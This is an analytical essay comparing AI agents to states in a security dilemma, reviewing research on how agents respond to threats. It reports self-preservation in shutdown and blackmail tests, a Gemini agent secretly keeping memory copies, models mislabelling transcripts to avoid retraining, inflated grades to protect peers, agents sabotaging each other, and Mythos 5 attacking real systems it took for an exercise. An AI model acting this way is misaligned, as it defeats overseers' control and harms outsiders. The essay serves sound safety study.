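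Faster recognition of a launch could also give leaders more time to think. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) says leaders could use that time to de-escalate, but warns that AI might report attacks that aren't happening. An attacker whose surveillance finds a mobile launcher may still fail to destroy it, because the launcher can move while the attacker passes on its position and the weapon travels. Tracking submarines would take a huge number of sensors, which are hard to power and to reach by radio under water. An uncrewed vehicle that could stay at sea for months might even strengthen a small country's ability to retaliate.

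Horowitz considers it most important that "militaries want their systems to work". That is true, but it proves less than he suggests, because wanting reliability does not protect an organisation from faults it has not imagined. NORAD wanted its systems to work too, yet its own line checks caused the false alarms of June 1980.

### Too much trust, then too little

Horowitz argues that each side may be right at a different time. He describes three stages in how people come to trust a new technology.

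At first, people expect more from a new technology than it can do. This is the period of automation bias, which he considers the most dangerous for strategic stability. After disappointments and accidents, trust can fall below what the improved technology deserves. Union generals in the American Civil War kept using familiar muzzle-loading rifles although better breech-loading and repeating rifles were available, which probably hurt their army. In early warning, an officer might ignore a system that had correctly recognised a false alarm. With more experience, people's trust comes to match the technology's actual performance.

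The stages are a simplified model, and Horowitz allows for exceptions. An early accident might lead a military to abandon a useful system. A little undue distrust might help in missile warning, because it protects against automation bias. In his research with Lauren Kahn, people who knew only a little about AI were especially prone to overconfidence, so he recommends training everyone who uses these systems, from duty officers to senior policymakers. The riskiest moment comes when a military is enthusiastic enough to deploy a system that is not yet reliable.

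Horowitz argues that how much risk a state takes at that moment depends mainly on its confidence in its second-strike capability. Such confidence may explain why senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear tasks. North Korea, or even Pakistan, might find automation more tempting. Russia has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear-armed submarines and bombers, which Horowitz links to its weakness in conventional forces. Autocratic rulers might have a further motive, because a machine will not refuse an order to launch.

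A worrying consequence of the argument is that the states with the most reason to automate would be those with the least time to respond and the greatest fear of a surprise attack. Those states would also find it hardest to wait and check whether a warning was a false alarm. The Soviet leaders of 1983 were in a similar position.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that researchers and policymakers focus so much on AI launching nuclear weapons that they neglect more realistic threats. Horowitz's account partly supports this, since the trouble in most of his scenarios comes from how people use the machine. But his account also weakens the hope that AI will free militaries from human weakness. As long as people decide whether to believe the machine, their fear and fatigue still affect decisions, and overconfidence in the machine becomes a new weakness.

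### The facts in dispute

The disagreement between Goldstein, those who fear deliberate conflict and those who expect AI to make fewer mistakes turns largely on these questions:

- **Do AI agents try to keep running or keep their goals, and why?** Goldstein and MIRI need agents to do this for the sake of their goals. If they do it only in contrived tests, both arguments lose much of their force for present systems.
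- **How do agents interpret ambiguous events?** If they often mistake accidents for attacks, they share a failing with militaries even without human emotions. The deliberate-conflict position predicts that such errors will become rarer as agents become more capable.
- **Do models show more restraint than people in a crisis?** Caplan's hope depends on it, at least where AI advises governments or acts for them.
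- **Does AI give people more time to decide, or less?** Faster detection adds minutes, but faster weapons and faster opponents take them away.
- **Who would gain by acting first?** The answer depends on how quickly agents gain power and on whether overseers could still stop one after it had acted.
- **Can either side make a promise that the other has reason to believe?** Reassurance could prevent a conflict that comes from fear. It would at best delay one that comes from greed.
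- **Does good behaviour now predict good behaviour later?** In a November 2026 discussion, the AI researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagreed about how much it matters that current systems mostly seem nice, according to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. If agents behave well only while they are weak or think someone is watching, the ability to test them is worth much less than it appears.

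## Do AI agents act to protect themselves?

A security dilemma needs two parties with something to lose. The overseers plainly have something to lose, but it is less clear whether an AI agent does. In tests, some models have acted to avoid being shut down or changed, though the same act can have very different explanations.

Suppose the agent that is moving a company's records to a new database blocks an order to shut down. It may value survival as an end in itself. It may only want to finish the job, which requires staying on, as in the instrumental argument. It may be protecting its current goals from overseers who plan to retrain it or replace it with a successor that works differently. Or it may be acting out a story, since language models learn from a great deal of fiction, and computers in fiction usually resist being shut down.

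Under each of these explanations, the agent would stop resisting under different conditions. If it only wanted to finish the task, it would accept shutdown once the records had been moved, or if its instructions clearly put shutdown first. If it were protecting its goals, it could hand over to a successor that shared them, but it would resist retraining even if it kept running. If it were acting out a story, its behaviour would depend on how dramatic the scene looked and which character it took itself to be. If it still resisted when the task was done, a successor shared its goals and the scene wasn't dramatic, that would suggest it valued survival for its own sake. Compliance wouldn't rule this out, because an agent may value survival a little but obedience more.

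### Blackmail at a fictional company

In 2025 Anthropic had 16 models from several developers handle email at a fictional company, where they could send messages without human approval. In one scenario, each model learned from the emails that an executive called Kyle Johnson planned to replace it later that day and was having an affair. Nobody told it to threaten him. In a second scenario, a rival firm asked the model for confidential blueprints.

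The researchers varied two possible motives separately. One was the threat of replacement. The other was a conflict between the company's new direction and a goal they had assigned to the model, usually to serve American interests. They ran each model 100 times in each condition. For seven of the models, the table gives the percentage of runs in which the model did the harmful thing.

| Model | Blackmail: threat and goal conflict | Blackmail: threat only | Leaking: goal conflict only |
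|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96 | 86 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 78 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 0 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79 | 66 | 73 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9 | 0 | 76 |

When the models faced neither the threat nor the conflict, none of them blackmailed anyone, and the only leak occurred in a single run of Llama 4 Maverick. So they were responding to the threat or the conflict rather than simply misusing any secret they found.

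The middle column is the study's best evidence of survival being valued for its own sake. In that condition, the model had no assigned goal, and according to the emails, its successor had exactly the same priorities and only performed better. Claude Opus 4 still used blackmail in 86 of 100 runs. GPT-4.1 fell from 80 runs to none without the goal conflict, as one would expect if it had only been serving its goal.

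The models' written reasoning in the threat-only runs varied. Some models wrote that self-preservation was critical, and some that they had served the company well, so removing them must be bad for it. Others wrote that they doubted the assurance about the successor because they could not verify it, which sounds more like protecting their goals than protecting themselves. Anthropic suspects several causes, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer.

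Self-preservation cannot explain the leaks in the last column. The emails guaranteed that the model would stay in place and made clear that leaking would not increase its influence, yet all 16 models leaked the blueprints at least sometimes.

The researchers deliberately left the models little choice. They repeatedly rewrote the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that anyone who took over from Kyle would agree with him. The affair and the shutdown also appeared close together, which may have hinted that the model was supposed to connect them. Anthropic found that models generally preferred ethical means when any were available. The 96% rate therefore applies to an agent with only one apparent way to avoid shutdown, and is weak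 evidence of how agents behave in ordinary office work. Even so, a direct instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced Claude Opus 4's rate only to 37%.

Anthropic also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test or a real deployment. In 500 runs, it called the situation real in 21.4% and a test in 64.8%, and gave no verdict in the rest. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs it called real and 6.5% of those it called a test. This counts against the idea that the model was only playing along with an obvious experiment. But a model's statement is not proof of what it believes, and a model already inclined to blackmail may be more likely to call the scene real. Asking the question also made blackmail much less common. Even if every run without a verdict had ended in blackmail, the overall rate would have been about 30%, compared with at least 86% when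 nobody asked.

A later experiment is more convincing because researchers changed the suspected cause directly. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) mentions that suppressing a newer model's internal signs of suspecting a test raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%. Awareness of the test had evidently been restraining the model, though it still behaved well in most cases without that awareness.

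### Playing a part

Anthropic's researchers later concluded that the model acted this way in large part because it treated the prompt, which featured an email system and a scheming executive, as the opening of a dramatic story. Nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models had consisted of conversations without tool use, *Teaching Claude Why* reports (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), and the model fell back on what its original training text had taught it about how an AI behaves in such a story.

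Two findings support this. In a related test, where a model could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers also reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training models on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on a large set of invented stories about well-behaved AIs, none of them about blackmail.

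If the model valued survival for its own sake, it is hard to explain why changing the name affected its behaviour, since the change did not alter what was at stake. The training result is less decisive, because good examples might improve a model's behaviour even if science fiction had not caused the problem. Playing a role also would not stop a model from sending the blackmail email.

Better training has since stopped Claude models from blackmailing in the original test. Anthropic's summary of *Teaching Claude Why* reports that no Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onwards has done so. But Haiku 4.5 had trained on scenarios much like the test, as had Sonnet 4.5, whose blackmail rate was near zero. Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those Sonnet 4.5 had trained on. The perfect scores of models after Haiku 4.5 are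 better evidence of a general improvement.

### Shutdown in the middle of a task

In a simpler test, Palisade Research, an American group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the model received a warning that asking for the next problem would shut it down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) avoided shutdown and went on to later problems in 88% to 95% of runs.

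Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Adding that they should comply even if the shutdown interrupted their work lowered Grok 4's rate to 67%. It fell to 2% when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over literally anything else.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), at Google DeepMind, thought that unclear instructions explained most of this. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, they ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted it as complying only if it asked for the next problem immediately. Under the original instructions, it did so in 7% of 1,000 runs. In the other 93%, it often tried to hand in its answers early or save its work, so not all of these runs were sabotage. When the researchers added a warning that a shutdown message might appear and an instruction to comply, compliance rose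 to 84%. It reached 100% when they wrote that shutdown took priority over every other instruction and explained how to comply. With the same wording, o3 and o4-mini made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs.

Two further variations come close to separating a wish to finish the task from a wish to survive. In one, the researchers kept the clear instructions but told Gemini that they would wipe it and replace it with a newer model, and it still complied every time. In the other, they used the original instructions but asked for the shutdown only after the model had submitted its answers, and all three models complied every time.

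Gemini's reasoning also suggests that it often misunderstood the exercise. In a third of the runs in which it failed to comply under the original instructions, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. There were fewer failures after an advance warning, but its reasoning raised that possibility in 89% of them. One of the researchers compared this to an escape room in which a voice announces that taking the key will end the game. A player might well assume that the announcement is part of the game.

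A commenter on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post objected that a model's obedience to clear instructions proves little. The model may still recognize that shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task, but give more weight to an explicit order. One of the researchers accepted that a model might reason this way, but distinguished this from a drive that it carries from one job to the next. He argued that if the goal comes from the instructions, developers can also put limits in the instructions. The commenter replied that a model that works out in every new job that staying on is useful would be about as dangerous as one with a permanent drive.

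Both have a point. The experiment gives almost no evidence that agents have a permanent drive to protect themselves. But they complied fully only when explicitly told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction, and few people think to include that when they give an agent a routine job.

Palisade thinks training most likely teaches some models to put finishing tasks ahead of following instructions carefully, according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*. It doesn't claim to have found a will to live. Resistance to shutdown did rise when the message said "You will never run again," but according to Futurism's *Go Out Swinging*, the researchers suspect that such dramatic wording makes models infer that they are in a fictional situation. Models also resisted when the message made clear that only their computer environment would shut down, which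 fits an agent trying to finish its work better than one protecting its existence.

Thorstad also notes that the tests involved no task in which carrying on would cause serious harm, and that a single study of a single task cannot support a broad conclusion. He argues that the problem lay largely with Grok 4, one of thirteen models. That is fair for models with clear instructions, but without such instructions the three most capable models all resisted.

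### Newer models in summer 2026

Lynch and colleagues used simulations to search for new failures in more than a dozen newer models. They found models helping a fraudulent company founder alter records and, in one case, coaching an employee to reveal a safety problem that management had dismissed. Neither involved a model trying to avoid being shut down. The researchers looked for scenarios in which models failed and tailored some to particular models, so the failure rates are a poor guide to which model is safest.

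One case looks more like an agent valuing survival for its own sake. Gemini 3.1 Pro, running as an agent, had standing instructions to accept a shutdown gracefully. When its operator told it to wind up its work, it wrote that it could not risk deletion and copied its memory files. When the operator asked it to remove the copies, it secretly kept one and wrote that it would be "proactive about my own continuity." The shutdown instructions were clear, so ambiguity explains this behaviour less well than it does in the maths test.

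But this is a single transcript, and the researchers give no rate for the behaviour. They based the scenario on a real incident earlier in the year, in which an agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code. It may have been easy for the model to play the part of a defiant machine. The real agent was trying to get its code accepted, so that incident shows an agent using coercion to complete a task when its survival was not threatened.

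### Protecting goals from training

The clearest evidence that models protect goals comes from an experiment in which nobody threatened the model. Lynch and colleagues showed models transcripts in which another model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, for example to help with mass surveillance, and asked them to judge whether it had followed its operator's instructions. Since it had refused, the correct label was "non-compliant".

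In one version, the prompt said that developers would use correctly labelled transcripts to train future models out of the behaviour in those transcripts. Claude Mythos Preview then gave the wrong label in 85.6% of its judgements. When the prompt said instead that the wrong label would lead to this training, the rate fell to 16.7%. For Claude Opus 4.8, it fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. The transcripts and correct answers were the same in both cases, so the stated effect on training must have changed the labels. Some models said so in their reasoning.

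A judge that objected to the exercise could have refused, and some did. When the researchers offered an official option to decline, Claude models used it for most judgements, but between 4.4% and 26.7% of judgements were still false, depending on the model. Models from other companies were much less affected in the main experiment, with GPT-5.5 giving the wrong label 11.1% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.1%. These lower rates may not reflect the models' general honesty, because the researchers had chosen refusals based on values that Claude models tend to hold.

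The prompt didn't specify whether the training would change the judge itself or some other Claude model. In some of its reasoning, Opus 4.8 assumed the training would change future versions of itself, while other judges objected only that an AI would learn to obey harmful requests. In either case, the judge was protecting a way of behaving, and its own survival was not at stake.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 sometimes considered the effects of training in test environments that had not mentioned it. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes the model reasoning that a bad action now could become more likely later if training rewarded it. In these examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, so the immediate effect could be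 benign. But a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well until training was over. Højmark and Newman guess that the habit grew out of earlier reasoning about how to earn rewards. If so, it is a by-product of training and could develop even in a model that had no original wish to stay the same.

### Protecting other models

In 2026 Yujin Potter and colleagues reported that models sometimes protect other models from shutdown. They gave a model the job of grading another AI agent's work, or of managing the server that held it, when doing the job properly would lead to the other agent's removal. Across eight models and six scenarios, some models inflated the grade, interfered with the shutdown or saved the other agent from deletion. Others openly refused the task. A model was more likely to protect a peer if its records described good past cooperation between them.

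An independent replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, tested five of the models and found an effect in the same direction in most scenarios, though its size matched the original less consistently. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rates differed from the original rates by more than 20 percentage points, perhaps because the model had changed in the meantime.

In some runs of the replication, the researchers replaced the other AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models they tested protected the human about as much as they protected the AI, so the behaviour doesn't look like loyalty among machines. It may be closer to reluctance to get a good colleague into trouble, although the researchers did not identify the cause.

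Concern for another model can also lead to deception. In a simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment because it believed the work would stop another model from withdrawing its consent. It secretly undermined the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Of the eleven other models, only Kimi K2.6 acted covertly, and in only one run, though many intervened openly without permission.

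Agents that protect each other could bring more parties into a conflict, even though this isn't strictly self-preservation. If overseers shut down one agent, another that they had never threatened might resist, much as a quarrel with one state can bring in its allies. *Peer preservation in LLMs* mentions a real incident in which OpenAI's agents, while breaking into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, set up their own message board and took unauthorised actions to help each other.

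### Threat without fear

The best-supported explanation is that AI agents protect themselves as a means to finishing a task. In the maths tests, researchers could remove the resistance to shutdown by letting the model finish or by giving shutdown priority over the task, and threatening to wipe the model did not bring the resistance back. The limited evidence from real use is consistent with this. Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 found unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it checked, though it may have missed some. The actions it found were aimed at completing the user's task and showed no sign of an independent goal.

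There is strong evidence that agents act to protect their goals in one setting, the labelling experiment, and suggestive evidence from GLM-5.3. Imitation probably explains much of the blackmail. The evidence that agents seek survival for its own sake comes mainly from the threat-only blackmail runs and the Gemini agent that kept a copy of its memory, though imitation or distrust of the successor could also explain those blackmail runs. Rajamanoharan and Nanda do not rule out a mild preference for survival that today's models override when instructions are clear.

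A security dilemma doesn't require anyone to feel fear. Jervis and Glaser's arguments about insecure states depend on what a government expects and how it responds, and would work just as well if its leaders were calm. Salib (2025), in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*, treats the blackmail results the same way. He calls the models' actions purposeful in the behaviourist sense, meaning that threats and incentives best predict them, and does not claim that the models have real intentions or experiences.

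Escalation also requires that an agent's response to a threat make the other side less safe. An agent that responds to a shutdown notice by asking for ten more minutes gives nobody a reason for alarm, but one that resorts to blackmail or falsifies labels does. Felt fear might still matter for other reasons, such as whether people would owe a frightened agent any consideration.

Why an agent resists determines how easily overseers can escape the dilemma. If it only wants to finish its work, they can let it finish or tell it plainly that shutdown comes first. No government could reassure a rival so easily. If the agent is acting out a story, a less dramatic shutdown notice or training on better stories might help. An agent that protects its goals is harder to manage, because the overseers' usual remedy is more training, which is what it is trying to avoid. If they discovered that it had hidden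 its objections, they would have good reason to test and retrain it more aggressively, which would give it more reason to hide them.

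## Do AI agents read ambiguous events as hostile?

An agent with a reason to resist interference still has to recognise it when it happens. Agents share files, budgets and computers with people and each other, and much of what disrupts their work is not aimed at them. Hostile attribution means taking an ambiguous or accidental act as intended harm.

### Three agents and one program

Anthropic staged a conflict of this kind in August 2026, after seeing something similar in real use. It instructed three copies of one model, running on separate machines, to rewrite the same program on a fourth machine, each in a different programming language. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. The researchers observed them for four hours and ran 120 episodes for each model.

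An agent in this position installs its version of the program and later finds another version in its place. Every model tested quickly assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing it. The agents began protecting their own work and sabotaging each other's. They disabled rivals' accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly found and stopped a rival's programs, and planted harmful code disguised as another agent's work.

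The runs ended in four ways: one agent won by force, locking the others out of the shared machine; all but one gave up; all three agreed to a truce; or time ran out before the conflict was settled. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

Agents that made peace often left written apologies, removed their harmful code, explained the conflicting orders and asked a person to decide. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had not. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents instead held a contest to see which programming language ran the program best, and the losing agents stopped following their users' instructions. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust.

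The 98% figure makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was, because in some runs it locked the other agents out before letting them back in and negotiating. Three software agents can recover from that, but if a state disabled a rival's forces before proposing talks, the talks might never happen.

### How far the agents misread each other

The agents' goals did conflict, because each had orders to rewrite the same program in a different language. Even an agent with complete information would have seen the others as obstacles. In Jervis's reading, the United States and Japan were in a similar position in the 1930s, and their threats mostly revealed a conflict that already existed.

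The agents saw malice where there was none, at least at first. The agent that replaced the program was following orders and did not know it was undoing anyone's work, so its escalation was inadvertent. The retaliation was deliberate, and once it began, each agent had real enemies.

The truces suggest that imagining malice contributed to the fighting. Agents often stopped fighting once they recognised that the others had conflicting orders and were not hostile, although the orders still conflicted as much as before. But many truces also involved setting the task aside until a person could rule on it, so the agents' willingness to wait could also explain why the fighting stopped. Telling all three agents about each other's orders at the start would help to separate these explanations. Human programmers in the same position would also be a useful comparison, since they too might suspect sabotage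 if their work kept disappearing.

Language models can attribute malice less often than people do. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, compared how people and models explained the behaviour of an insurance employee who discovered that colleagues had misled customers. People said he wanted to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues in 8.5% to 16.3% of their answers, depending on what he did next. Google's model Gemma 4 gave such a motive in at most 1% of its answers. As far as the researchers could tell from the model's internal activity in a similar scenario about a doctor, its answers did not leave out a more malicious interpretation.

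When the story included a grudge, however, the model named a hostile motive in 55% to 93% of its answers. A sentence of similar length about moving an armchair had little effect. The model therefore tended not to infer malice unless the text gave a reason to. In Anthropic's experiment, repeatedly losing its work may have given each agent such a reason. This is a guess, because the two studies used different models, and Wu and Shi's model was judging a stranger who had done nothing to it.

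### Trusting liars

Agents can also be too trusting. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent that a scout might lie. But the scouts' reports overlapped, so a careful agent could catch the liar when two others contradicted it.

Newer models were generally better at discounting the liar. As the liar lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. But agents that had imagined sabotage in one experiment failed to suspect a real deceiver in another.

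In a third experiment, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong choice, but each agent also had private facts that together pointed to the right one. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time and the other models' groups only 17% to 36%, though a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. The groups failed because agents did not insist on the facts only they knew, or because the others gave those facts too little weight.

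Making agents more suspicious would help against the liar, but it could make these groups even worse at listening to a lone dissenter. It may also make agents more aggressive. Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation gives an example in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. After Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, Claude lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in a simulated market. Anthropic blamed the combination of this training and some business training, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left both out of Opus 4.8's training.

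AI agents have also been credulous outside such games. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave agents email accounts, chat access and control of their own computers for two weeks in February 2026, while twenty researchers tried to make them fail. Some agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, and some were vulnerable to impersonation. One agent agreed to keep a secret for a stranger and wiped its owner's email setup when the stranger pressed it to delete the evidence. Because the researchers were looking for weaknesses, these cases show that such failures can happen, but not how often they do.

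### A two-dollar crime

The best-known case of an agent mistaking a routine event for an attack comes from *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which had models run a simulated vending business. Each agent started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, ordered stock by email and told a helper program to load the machine.

In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet believed its stock had arrived before it had, so the helper found nothing to load. The agent also misremembered the rules and thought the business would fail after ten days without sales. It searched for a support team that did not exist, then announced that it had closed the business.

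The simulation kept charging the daily fee. The agent believed it no longer had a business, so it reported the charges to the FBI as "an ongoing automated cyber financial crime". It calculated that $24 had been stolen. When it received automatic reminders to continue its work, it refused on the grounds that this was now a police matter.

If the agent really had closed the business, further charges would have been suspicious. Its mistake was its earlier belief that it had closed the business. Checking the charge again would not have corrected that belief, because the charge was real. An officer would make a similar mistake by interpreting an alarm correctly but starting with far too high an estimate of the risk of war.

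Claude 3.5 Haiku went further and accused a supplier of taking payment without sending the goods. The supplier had sent them, but the agent had checked its stock only once, before they arrived. It wrote to him every day and shortened its deadline for legal action from 30 days to one second. By the 77th day it was demanding $30,926.50 for an order worth $272.50.

These are old models, and the researchers ran each only five times. Other models made mistakes because of the same confusion about deliveries but did not accuse anyone. Gemini 1.5 Pro's output became despairing, and o3-mini stopped using its tools correctly. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared that its business had failed, but much later it worked out what had happened from the date on a delivery email and made some sales. Hostile attribution was thus one of several responses to an event the agent did not understand. Backlund and Petersson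 note that a person could have recovered simply by checking the stock again later.

### Taking the real world for an exercise

In November 1983, some Soviet forces treated NATO's exercise Able Archer as a possible attack. In incidents that came to light in 2026, Claude models instead treated attacks on real systems as part of an exercise.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases that each began as a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of data. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a setup error had given it access.

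To get harmful code onto its practice target, Mythos 5 uploaded it to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed the code, probably all belonging to security companies that check new uploads. One machine leaked its passwords, and the model used them to enter that company's live database.

The model had plenty of evidence that all this was real. Anthropic later showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result the model had received, one at a time and without the preceding events. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, while the model had described about 1% of them that way during the incident. When the security companies' machines installed its code, the model took them for scripted characters in the exercise. The KGB had reasoned similarly when it warned its officers that the West would disguise an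 attack as manoeuvres. Almost nothing can correct a belief like this if its holder can dismiss contrary evidence as part of the deception or simulation.

An honest mistake does not fully explain the upload. Anthropic replayed the moment before the model committed to it and added evidence that the internet was real. The model then said that the internet might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead in roughly 45% of replays with or without the added evidence. When told plainly that it was connected to a live machine on the public internet, it never uploaded the code by its original route. The model was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no operator would read its answer.

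In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents largely to operational failures, because the models' output described their targets as simulated. By September, it had concluded that Mythos 5 had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. An agent trying to finish a task can find reasons to think nobody will be hurt, much as a government that wants a war can find reasons to think the enemy is about to attack.

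The other cases were different. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company's website, but assumed it had permission because the company had almost the same name as its fictional target. An unreleased research model tested at length whether the internet was real and concluded that it was in a sealed replica. It stopped its attack when it recognised a company's name, but stopped in only 5.5% of replays. When the researchers gave this model an approved way to abandon an impossible task, the model took it every time, within four steps of losing its original target. An early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon its task eight times, but a faulty command kept it working.

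Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in July 2026, in tests where it had deliberately enabled internet access. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure a volunteer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

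Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where it answered, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser extent.

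Defenders cannot see that an intruder thinks it is in an exercise. If one of these models had entered a military network during a crisis, the defenders would have seen a real intrusion and might have blamed a rival state. That would have been accidental escalation, with both sides misreading the situation.

### Why testing makes the mistake likely

Developers train and test models largely in simulations, so a model that guesses it is in one is usually right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 999 of every 1,000 settings a model encounters are simulated. The model then sees a sign that its setting is real, such as a genuine security certificate, which appears in half of real settings and 0.5% of simulated ones. In a million settings, 500 of the 1,000 real ones would show the sign, as would 4,995 of the 999,000 simulated ones. The chance that the model's setting is real is therefore still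 only about 9%.

A second, independent sign of the same strength would raise the chance to 91%. Mythos 5 saw far more than two signs, so the rarity of real settings alone cannot justify its conclusion. The signs are much weaker evidence, though, if the model assumes that anyone who could fake one would fake the rest. In one replay, it described a website as either real or "a very complete simulation" and carried on.

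A 9% chance of harming real people doesn't justify carrying on, because needless caution in a simulation does little harm, while an attack on a real company may do a great deal. In the constitution it uses to train Claude, Anthropic recommends behaving as if the consequences may be real, as cheema notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026).

Models are also becoming more alert to tests. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested influenced a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The models were right that the audits were tests, but guessing correctly there may make them more likely to mistake real use for a test. cheema complains that Anthropic does not say whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse.

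Anthropic found a possible source of the habit in training. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that the website or program it was using was simulated. These were in fact simulations, but the excuse is dangerous in a system that cannot reliably tell a simulation from the real thing. The researchers found no definite root cause, and such excuses became rarer as training went on. More training on tasks that rewarded the model for respecting limits, such as by accepting that a task was impossible, reduced biased reasoning.

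In a simulated copy of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Yet Mythos 5 made truces in 98% of its conflicts and was the best at detecting the lying scout, so skill at judging other agents evidently did not keep it from misjudging its surroundings.

### Giving agents something to fear

Detecting a threat is different from acting on the belief that one exists. Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, studied how agents act on that belief in a simulated town. They divided 25 language-model agents into two groups and let them work, talk and make plans for three simulated days. Throughout, they used the software to tell each agent repeatedly whether it felt that the other group threatened its safety and resources, its values and traditions,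 both or neither.

Agents that believed their safety was at risk committed more hostile acts. A threat to their values had about half the effect, and added almost nothing when the agents already feared for their safety. Hostility rose sharply at the start and then declined. It was lower in the hour after friendly contact between the groups, even though the software kept sending the agents warnings that they were in danger. The contact may not have caused this, because the agents chose when to meet and the more peaceful ones may have sought more contact.

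The researchers also directly shifted the model's internal activity towards the pattern associated with threat. This made its responses modestly more hostile, which suggests that the agents were not just following a hint in their instructions.

The study supports one link in the spiral model, from perceived threat to hostility, in systems that need not feel fear. It provides little evidence on whether agents see threats that are not there, because the researchers supplied the threats. They also chose models from the French company Mistral because popular models such as ChatGPT and Claude suppress hostility, so the results are a poor guide to how often the popular models would turn hostile.

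### One mistake in many copies

Jervis argued that people in governments see other actors as more coordinated and deliberate than they are, and take harmful side effects as intended. The agents that fought over the program made the same errors. They also had the difficulty that an agent's instructions describe its own task and often don't mention anyone else's. Anthropic thinks the worst conflicts arose because the older models repeatedly failed to consider what the others were trying to do.

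People also fit new evidence to what they already believe, and Mythos 5 did so to an extreme degree. Its own recent actions seem to have made it more likely to continue. It stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the exercise's limits was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more steps since the reminder. Soviet leaders' fears can be explained by their memories of 1941, whereas this model's bias built up within a single task.

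The greatest difference between AI agents and people is that agents exist in identical copies. Suppose three officers each have a 5% chance of misreading a signal. If their errors are independent, all three will misread it about one time in 8,000. Three copies of one model with the same information might all misread it 5% of the time.

Copies of a model behave very alike. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of a project the same name. In another, agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma all defected at the same moment. Agents that shared a limited computer system sent it so many requests that, in one run, it accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. Anderson argues that such shared failures make even temporary misbehaviour dangerous, because one misleading feature of a shared workplace could affect every agent there at once. He recommends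 monitoring agents with a different model, preferably one from a different family.

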